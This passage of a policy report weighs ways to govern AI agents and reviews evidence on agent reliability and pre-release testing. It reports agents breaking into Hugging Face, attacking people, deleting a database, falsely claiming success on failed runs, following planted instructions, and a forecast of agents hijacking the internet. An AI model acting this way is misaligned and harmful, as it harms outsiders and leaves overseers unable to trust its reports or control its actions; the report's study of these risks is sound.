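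The Hugging Face break-in fits that answer surprisingly well, but it still counts against staged release. Milder failures came first, in May and early July, but OpenAI did not connect them. On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, reporting no serious circumvention of safeguards since it had restored access. The same day, it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier. The account may well have been accurate, because the break-in came from a test rather than from employees' everyday use. But a developer can learn from deployment only if it notices what its agents are doing, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

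OpenAI also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially when training methods change.

### Govern the use

An unreliable model cannot pay the wrong refund if it has no access to the payment system. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, build on this point in advising companies to adapt the controls they already use for employees. A company that delegates work to an agent keeps all its legal obligations, and regulators such as the US banking agencies increasingly expect it to guard against unauthorised actions. The lawyers therefore recommend that it restrict what the agent can access, require approval for some steps, keep logs, and periodically test whether the agent respects its limits when someone tries to persuade it to ignore them. If the agent exceeds its authority, the company can narrow its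 permissions, retrain it, suspend it or retire it.

This approach is appealing because nobody has to settle whether agents in general are safe. Employers limit how much money a new clerk can pay out and have someone check the large amounts, rather than demanding proof that the clerk will never make a mistake. The approach also lets a hospital and a shop set different limits for the same model, which a developer cannot easily do when it makes one release decision for everybody.

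Agents differ from employees in one important respect, which is that many customers use the same model. A shop can get rid of a clerk's carelessness by dismissing the clerk, but if it retires a careless agent, the same model goes on working for every other customer. A fraudster who finds a sentence that fools one agent can also try it on the others, whereas a trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next.

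Medeiros, Roosa and Tang, of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, want harder limits than an employee handbook can provide. They criticise companies for trying to correct agents after deployment with "Band-Aid" measures, and recommend building fixed rules into the system about which tools an agent can call and when. They compare these rules to automated aircraft controls that stop a pilot's unsafe action before it takes effect. For example, a payment system could cap each customer's refunds at $100. The cap would block refunds beyond that amount whether they resulted from a fraudster's hidden instruction or the agent's own error, because it does not depend on what the model outputs.

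Fixed rules make an agent less flexible, and with enough of them it becomes a workflow in Anthropic's sense. Companies buy agents partly to handle cases that nobody planned for, and nobody will have written rules for those cases.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organisation that authorises an action and answers for it should decide whether it goes ahead. Wang separates this power from the power to limit what a model can do at all. A developer may know its model best, but it does not know a hospital's legal duties or a bank's contracts. It would also have "authority without consequence" if it made the final decision on a transfer but did not bear the loss when the transfer went wrong.

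Wang reads much official guidance as already supporting this view. Singapore's framework for agentic AI calls for meaningful human control and keeps the organisations that deploy agents accountable for them. NIST, the US standards agency, addresses its voluntary framework to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, and expects them to apply it according to their own tolerance for risk. The EU divides the duties but places more weight on the developer. Wang works for a company, and the paper promotes Wang's own scheme for recording and approving agents' actions, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution. Wang also accepts that developers should decide whether to release a model's most dangerous capabilities at all, so the view applies to everyday business actions rather than to every release.

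The principle that whoever bears the consequences should decide often counts against leaving decisions to deployers, because the consequences often fall on other people. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had not deployed anything. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running its own model, so no separate customer could have imposed tighter permissions. Agents with no route to the internet could not have broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had to impose that restriction on itself, and nobody at Hugging Face had any say in it.

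### Require proof first

Supporters of proof first conclude that a developer should have to show that its agent is acceptably safe before releasing it. One reason is that agents have affected people and organizations that had not agreed to be involved. These include Hugging Face in OpenAI's test, the Philadelphia police, who received a false tip, and a software maintainer whom an agent pressured during AISI's evaluation. Another is that the developer knows more about the model than anyone else and earns money by releasing it.

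The burden of proof matters most where evidence is thin, as it usually is for agents. Staufer and colleagues' index includes 25 agents without published safety tests. Whether they should be on the market depends on whether a lack of evidence counts for or against release. If it counts against, none of them should be there until their developers publish some evidence.

Other industries have long put this burden on the maker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where certification requires a system to behave consistently, limit the harm when it fails and degrade predictably under stress. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a maker cannot demonstrate that rate with a few test flights and has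 to analyse how the system could fail.

Rabanser and colleagues propose something similar for agents. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot to live use. Their safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

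Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a severe one. A refund agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks would score 0.99, and so would one that commits a severe violation in 1%, though most shops would much rather have the first. A minimum score is therefore not enough, and whoever sets it also needs to see frequency and severity separately, as Rabanser and colleagues report them. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

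Their recommendation is milder than the position it supports. They write that an organisation "could" require such thresholds, and do not call for a general ban on unproven agents. They want requirements to become stricter as supervision decreases, because an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They also warn that developers could train agents to score well without making them safer, and that companies could cite good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. They think capability alone will not solve the problem, partly because they measured only small gains in reliability over 24 months of new models.

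Amodei goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that portrays political institutions as slow. According to Wang, Amodei argues there that frontier models should undergo technical testing and audits, and that release should be blocked or reversed if a model does not meet a high enough standard. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included risk assessment, testing and auditing among five principles for legislation.

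Amodei would also keep developers liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Lawsuits can compensate outsiders after they are harmed, but can do little about harm that money can't repair, and Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. His company, Anthropic, would have to follow these rules too, which counts in his favour. But a company of its size can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor can, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators.

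The comparison with aircraft is limited because agent developers, unlike aircraft makers, often don't know even roughly what people will do with their product. If Anthropic is right about the limits of tests before deployment, demanding complete proof amounts to a ban. Supporters can avoid this by asking for less than complete proof. A shop's agent that can pay no more than $100 needs far less evidence than one that changes prescriptions, and its developer could make the case for that use alone.

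The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that proof will be too easy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the major developers already test their models before release, but no consequence follows when a test goes badly.

OpenAI has moved some way towards proof first since the Hugging Face break-in. In November 2026 it wrote that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows its releases. But OpenAI, which wants to release the model, still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

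### Limit autonomy or slow down

The more control people give an agent, the more damage it can do when something goes wrong. OpenAI, which also favours learning through deployment, acknowledges in its safety principles that the potential consequences of misaligned AI grow with the AI's power. Supporters of limits add that copies of a model share its faults. If a model tends to delete records to fix problems, every company that gives it access to live records faces the same risk. Because so many agents run on models from the same few companies, one such fault could appear in many products at once.

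Faults shared by every copy are also easier to repair while the developer hosts the model. OpenAI can retrain a model or add a filter and improve every copy it runs, whereas an employer cannot retrain all its clerks at once. How worrying shared faults are therefore depends on whether the developer finds them before they do serious harm. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot fix the copies that other people run.

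The modest version of this view is a ceiling on autonomy, under which agents could draft and propose but a person would have to approve anything with serious consequences. This would have saved Lemkin's database if the person approving had been paying attention. It would also lose much of the time agents save. Rabanser and colleagues stop short of a ceiling, since they would let an agent work alone once it met a high enough standard.

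The more ambitious version would slow the development of the models themselves. In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces the text. The signatories warn that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that people could become unable to understand or control the resulting models. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

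The request is narrower than some headlines suggested. The signatories are concerned about AI that builds better AI, rather than agents that handle refunds for shops, and they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option of slowing later. The letter therefore does not support delaying agents in general.

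The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Saachi Jain, who later explained why OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, almost 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, against about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Endorsing a future option requires little of a company today, so the individual signatures may be better evidence of how worried people inside these companies are.

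The signatories attribute the lack of unilateral action to competition, arguing that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, while the most capable models still arrive at about the same time. That explains quite well why companies keep racing to build better models, but it is a weaker excuse for failing to seal a test environment or watch the logs.

Some people wanted much stronger wording. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this way about its chance of collapse. Mowshowitz supported the letter but would also require any company that cannot meet safety requirements to pause its training until it can, which combines proof first with slowing down.

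By September, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to start slowing down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in showed him what a large group of agents might do. The break-in did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

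This forecast assumes that agents will become much more capable while remaining about as misaligned as they were in July. Anthropic's tests give some reason to doubt that misalignment will stay the same, because its newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 in a simulated exercise. But they still did so about 30% of the time, and a more capable model needs fewer attempts to do serious damage.

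Amodei argues for slowing now rather than earlier because developers finally have something to study. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and he compares learning about alignment from them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models cheat, deceive and break into systems, so researchers could use the extra time to find out why. He thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

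His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements that include authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. The plan needs evaluators because no company will slow down for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four groups that OpenAI chose in November but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

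Amodei would let training continue. In his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would restrict China's access to advanced chips so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown. The newspaper also mentions that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is unclear whether this gives him a reason to favor a slowdown or oppose it, since a slowdown would delay Anthropic's products but could also protect its position.

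Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to reduce the danger Amodei describes, since the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for the public.

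### Where the four part

People disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. The lawyers who want companies to govern their own agents are thinking about refunds, records and customer data. Amodei is thinking about thousands of highly capable agents attacking the internet. Both could be right, and a regulator could let a shop govern its own agent while requiring proof of safety for models that can break into other companies' systems.

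Another part concerns fairness, and no experiment will settle it. Even if staged release prevents more harm in the long run than it causes, Hugging Face might reasonably object that it never agreed to suffer the harm OpenAI learned from, especially if OpenAI keeps most of the profit.

The remaining disagreements are about facts, and the answers would favour different policies.

| Question | If yes | If no |
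|---|---|---|
| Do agents become more reliable as they become more capable? | Better models will solve part of the problem, which helps the case for staged release | Agents will take on more serious work and fail nearly as often, which helps the case for limiting autonomy |
| Can tests before release show that severe failures are rare? | Developers can meet a demand for proof | A strict demand becomes a ban, and a lax one becomes a formality |
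| Do limited permissions and human approval prevent most serious harm? | Deployers can safely use agents that are somewhat unreliable | The decision to release a model matters much more |
| Do developers hold models back when their own evidence is bad? | Regulators can rely more on developers' judgment | Someone outside the company has to be able to stop a release |
| Can regulators find out what they need to know and act in time? | Proof first and agreed slowdowns are enforceable | Both depend largely on the companies' goodwill |

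Staged release depends more than any other view on mild failures continuing to arrive before severe ones, and a good record so far cannot guarantee that they will. OpenAI had about six weeks of warning before the Hugging Face break-in. If AI development is speeding up, as Amodei believes, developers may have less time to act on the next warning.

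## Whether agents grow more reliable as they grow more capable

Suppose the shop's refund agent gets 90% of requests of a certain kind right. If its mistakes are independent, it will handle five in a row correctly 59% of the time (0.9^5) and twenty in a row only 12% of the time. A model that got 99% right would handle five in a row correctly 95% of the time. Better models alone could therefore fix much of the problem, and a developer might reasonably wait for them.

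A model can become more capable by succeeding occasionally at tasks it used to fail every time. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, and in all five only 3% of the time. One success is enough for a demonstration, but a shop that leaves the agent unsupervised needs it to succeed every time. If new models mostly add occasional successes, waiting for more capable models will not improve reliability much, and someone will have to require it separately.

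### Measuring reliability apart from success

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, object that this hides how the agent fails. For example, two refund agents could both succeed 90% of the time. One always handles nine kinds of request correctly and gets the tenth wrong, so the shop can send the tenth kind to a clerk. The other gets one request in ten wrong at random, so the shop cannot tell which one to check.

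Their measure of outcome consistency separates the two agents. For each kind of task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall figure is the average over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. (With only five runs per task the estimate comes out somewhat high, at about 0.71 on average for the second agent.)

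Engineers in older fields usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet apply to agents, because nobody can list all the requests and web pages an agent will have to handle, and because an agent can reach the right result by unsafe steps. They instead measure twelve narrower properties, divided into four groups.

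| Dimension | Metric | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of one task |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | The mix of action types across runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions across runs |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls across runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with and without tool failures |
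| Robustness | Environment | Success with original and altered data formats |
| Robustness | Prompts | Success with original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
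| Safety | Harm | The severity of violations, where there are any |

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. Tau-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

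Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword the instructions as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how badly.

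### Uneven progress

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both tau-bench and GAIA. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The average excludes safety because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe, but safety was one of the areas that improved. Recent frontier models broke markedly fewer rules on tau-bench, and most remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, as in the $400 refund.

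Recent models, especially Claude models, are also better calibrated than older ones, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that claims 90% confidence on every refund and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which refunds to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably and has worsened in some of the newest models. On tau-bench, it has generally improved from a very low level, but most models' confidence still carried almost no information about whether they were right.

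Consistency improved least. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They chose similar types of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA their costs also varied a lot. Most models handled failing tools well, but rewording the instructions was surprisingly harmful. Several models did much worse on GAIA when the same question was phrased as a hurried user might write it.

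Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. The way consistency is scored probably also explains part of the result. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. If a better model raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, the score falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. A drop in consistency can therefore be a step toward reliability, and a developer deciding whether to wait should check whether success rates on most tasks are above or below 50%.

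The study has other weaknesses, several of which the researchers acknowledge. It used only two benchmarks, which cover little of what agents do, and ran each with a single scaffold, the software that feeds a model its instructions and runs its tools. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the study does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers turned off a setting that makes a model's output more random, but they could not do this for six of the 15 models. These were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting and do not let users change the setting. Most of the six were recent, which may have made the newer generation look less consistent than it is.

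These weaknesses matter more because the results have already reached policymakers. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a public request for information, cites an earlier, 14-model edition of the study as evidence that agents are unreliable "even without adversaries".

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also argue that tests like theirs could have exposed the faults in Replit's agent and OpenAI's Operator before release. That claim benefits from hindsight, since someone would have had to think of testing a code freeze.

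### Errors over many steps

Even a very low error rate becomes a problem when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To finish 50 steps 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

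The same arithmetic gives some reason to wait, because a small improvement in a model can greatly improve its performance on long tasks. Halving the error rate per step, from 1% to 0.5%, doubles the length of task that an agent can finish half the time, from about 69 steps to about 138.

Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps underestimates an agent's reliability, because agents often notice and repair their mistakes. If each step goes right the first time with probability p and the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, each step ends well with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p at 99% and r at 80%, this is 99.8%, and the agent finishes the 50-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 61% without repairs. Programming suits this kind of repair because the agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong and rewrite the code.

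There is no such chance with the $400 refund, because the payment goes through without an error. Trying to recover can also cause harm. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, had a tool return an error that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. A careful agent would check before trying again. Averaged over 16 models, agents mishandled the error in about half of the runs, and in about 41% of the mishandled runs they duplicated the action, which in a shop could mean paying the customer twice.

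Multiplying per-step success rates can also overestimate reliability, because it assumes that the hundredth step is no harder than the first. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that failure compounds non-linearly with task length. A constant error rate would have that effect too, so the conclusion alone doesn't show that agents get worse as a task goes on. Better evidence comes from a 2025 study cited in the review, in which web agents succeeded at 40–50% of short tasks but at fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. The agents lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. Newer models may well handle this better, and the review reports substantial progress in choosing single tools, short web tasks and narrow coding tasks.

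### Longer tasks at 50% and 80%

The strongest evidence for waiting comes from time horizons. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, runs an agent on each task six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people need. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult the task is, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown along very similar trends. If that continues, agents will eventually succeed 80% of the time on the tasks they now complete half the time.

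Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). Blockchain News' *claude mythos hits 3 hour metr horizon* gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of at least five. This comparison is rough because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks and Blockchain News is a secondary source.

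If the risk of failure per hour of work had been constant, the length would have fallen by a factor of only about three. Differences between tasks probably explain some of the extra drop. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon therefore combines tasks that an agent cannot do with tasks that it does inconsistently, and a company that knew which were which could assign work accordingly.

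The 80% horizon has still grown quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and median forecasts for the end of 2026 ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. If the figure for Mythos Preview is right, the model reached the bottom of that range about seven months early. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of accurate predictions, expects agents to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

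A failure rate of 20% would still be far too high for refunds. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two figures for Mythos Preview puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, but this extrapolates far outside the data and is useful only as a rough estimate. If that horizon doubled about every four months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports the 80% horizon has, it would take more than two years to reach eight hours. Waiting might work eventually, but it would not help with agents that companies want to release this year.

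Unlike most work, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and can be scored by a program. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the quality of the result as a whole. In OpenAI's internal work, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Counting these tasks as successes shows how productive agents and people are together, but not how often the agents would have succeeded alone.

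People also give better agents harder work. A shop might start an agent on $20 refunds, then assign it insurance disputes as soon as it can handle most disputes. The agent may then fail as often as before, with more money at stake.

### Less helpful surroundings

Lia and Dipta published the most useful later test in September 2026. They used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, and gave 16 models the same 618 tasks, both without hazards and with up to four. The hazards were the unclear tool error, instructions planted in a record that the agent reads, a request to change something in an app outside the task, and an instruction from somebody without the authority to give it, such as a friend's email proposing a different password from the one the user had chosen.

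The average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the hazards applicable to a task were present. The five models that scored best in clean conditions differed greatly.

| Model | No hazards | Unclear tool error | Instruction from another person | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 96.2% | 45.6% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 79.1% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 88.2% | 35.4% | 45.8% |
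| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 76.7% | 24.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 91.0% | 66.7% | 72.5% |

(The columns for single hazards cover only tasks where that hazard made sense, which may be why some models did better against all of them than against one.)

Lia and Dipta emphasise that the hazards lowered the strongest models' success rates most, by an average of 46.7 percentage points for the top five compared with 24.5 for the bottom five. But the bottom five completed only 44% of tasks without the hazards, so they had less to lose. Proportionally, the top five lost about half of their successes and the bottom five about 56%. The top five also completed more than twice as many tasks with the hazards present, so capability clearly helps.

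Greater capability helps with some hazards more than others. Across the 16 models, the unclear tool error did less damage as capability rose, and Fable 5.1 and Astra lost almost nothing to it. Instructions from other people did more damage as capability rose, partly because stronger agents came across them more often. As models improve, they seem to overcome technical faults sooner than confusion about whose instructions to follow.

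The contrast between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is the best evidence that reliability is separate from capability. In clean conditions, Gemini led by less than two points. With all the hazards present, Astra succeeded at 72.5% of tasks and Gemini at 27.5%. Both models date from September 2026, so model age cannot explain the gap. Each model ran only once, but a 45-point difference over hundreds of tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

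Allowing repeated attempts did not make up for the hazards either. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in a single attempt, but with hazards it solved only 44% in at least one of four attempts. The gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time widened from 9 points on clean tasks to 27 with hazards. On average across the models, the agent claimed success at the end of 88% of failed runs with hazards, so a user who relied on its report would usually not have known that the run had failed.

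Lia and Dipta designed the hazards themselves, and the results depend on the details of the design. Agents lost 3.6% of their successes when planted instructions came in an email and 24.3% when they came in a text message. In 195 of the 206 scenarios, Lia and Dipta also added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails. The clean version had the same sentence, so the comparison is fair, but an agent told to read the messages has some reason to think they are relevant to the task.

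Tests with more frequent tool failures also give less encouraging results than Rabanser and colleagues' fault test. *Claw-Eval* (2026) disrupted up to 60% of three models' tool calls with errors or delays. The agents succeeded at least once in three attempts almost as often as before, but succeeded in all three much less often. (For an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt, these two rates would be 99.9% and 73%.) Gemini 3.1 Pro started ahead of GLM-5-Turbo, a Chinese model, but its rate of succeeding in all three attempts fell by nearly twice as much.

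The difference may come from how Rabanser and colleagues injected their faults. In their published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of all calls would fail permanently. Most agents score close to the maximum on that metric, and the test is probably too easy to show much about recovery.

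*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, found that the best models on short tasks were not always the best on very long ones, and that variation between runs grew most for frontier models. Some of that growth is probably arithmetic, since a model that almost never fails short tasks starts with hardly any variation. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way, and it means a company cannot safely choose an agent for long jobs by its results on short ones.

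### What would settle the question

A convincing test would follow several developers' models over several generations. It would keep the tasks, hazards and scaffolds fixed and repeat the runs enough times to separate bad luck from inability. It would also compare models that do equally well in clean conditions, as Astra and Gemini do. Developers should not see the hazards in advance, because they could then train for those hazards alone.

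Waiting for more capable models would be a reasonable policy if equally capable models were about equally reliable and each generation lost less to the hazards than the one before, provided this held for money and medical records as well as code. If models with nearly perfect clean scores kept losing a large share of their successes to the hazards, or if equally capable models continued to differ widely in reliability, reliability would need a separate requirement. The evidence so far favours a separate requirement, although Astra's result shows that a developer can do much better than its rivals, and one more generation could change that conclusion. Neither result would be much evidence about very rare, severe failures, which barely affect a success rate.

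Developers and regulators can require a reliability test before they know whether reliability improves with capability. If it does, the next generation of models will pass easily, and the requirement will add little burden beyond the testing itself. If it does not, the test will identify unreliable models that would have been approved on their capability scores alone.

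## Whether tests before release can show that serious failures are rare

A few hundred test runs can show that a refund agent gets one refund in twenty wrong. Even if every run goes well, it takes far more runs to show that the agent will almost never do something much worse, such as deleting the shop's order records.

### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose the agent has the same chance, p, of a severe failure on every task, and that one task has no effect on the next. Its chance of getting through n test runs without a severe failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the developer can ask how large p could be before such a good result would be surprising. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance, so the upper bound on p is the solution of

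(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1 in 100, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

The bound means that an agent that fails more than once in 10,000 tasks would have had less than a 5% chance of producing 30,000 clean runs. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the agent fails less often than that. A single failure in testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 runs for the same bound. If the developer retrains the model to fix the failure, it strictly has to start again, because the clean runs came from a different model.

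*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied the same reasoning to aircraft. By the rule of three, showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years of testing on 10,000 computers at once. Butler and Finelli also rejected a shortcut in which separate teams write versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. Voting helps a great deal if the versions fail independently, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the versions do fail independently would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

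Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, for somebody with no other information, software that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again. More generally, after n runs without a failure, the chance of m more is about n/(n + m). An agent that completed 30,000 test runs without a severe failure would therefore have only about a 3% chance of completing its next million tasks without one, and a popular agent could complete a million tasks very quickly.

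Self-driving cars raised the same difficulty. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a maker's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Agents are much cheaper to test than cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on a simulated company network that AISI had built to be hard to break into, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, which a large developer can easily afford. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in a million would cost about $500 million, though most agents do much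 shorter tasks, which would cost less to test. For moderately rare failures, money is a smaller obstacle than making the test runs resemble real use.

### When the runs are a poor sample

The rule of three assumes that test tasks are a random sample of the tasks that customers will bring. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 test runs without a severe failure, which by this rule bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a system refuses the agent's request for access in only 30 of those runs, but will do so in 5% of real tasks. Those 30 runs bound the rate of severe failure after a refusal at only about 10%. The bound on severe failures from this cause alone is then 5% of 10%, or 1 in 200 real tasks, which is fifty times the original bound. If the tests had included no refusals, they would put no bound on the rate of severe failure after a refusal.

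AISI's simulated network shows how hard it is to imitate the real world, even with expert help. A security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run. But Help Net Security reports that no security staff responded to the attacks, an important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models an unintended route. These differences made the network easier to attack than AISI had planned. But it also had none of the old, neglected systems that often make real companies vulnerable, and nobody knows how far this offsets the other differences.

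Repeating the same tasks also adds less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 100 attempts at each of 300 tasks. If the agent does the same thing every time it sees a task, the developer has only 300 independent observations, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. In general, n runs with m attempts per task are equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 600 independent runs.

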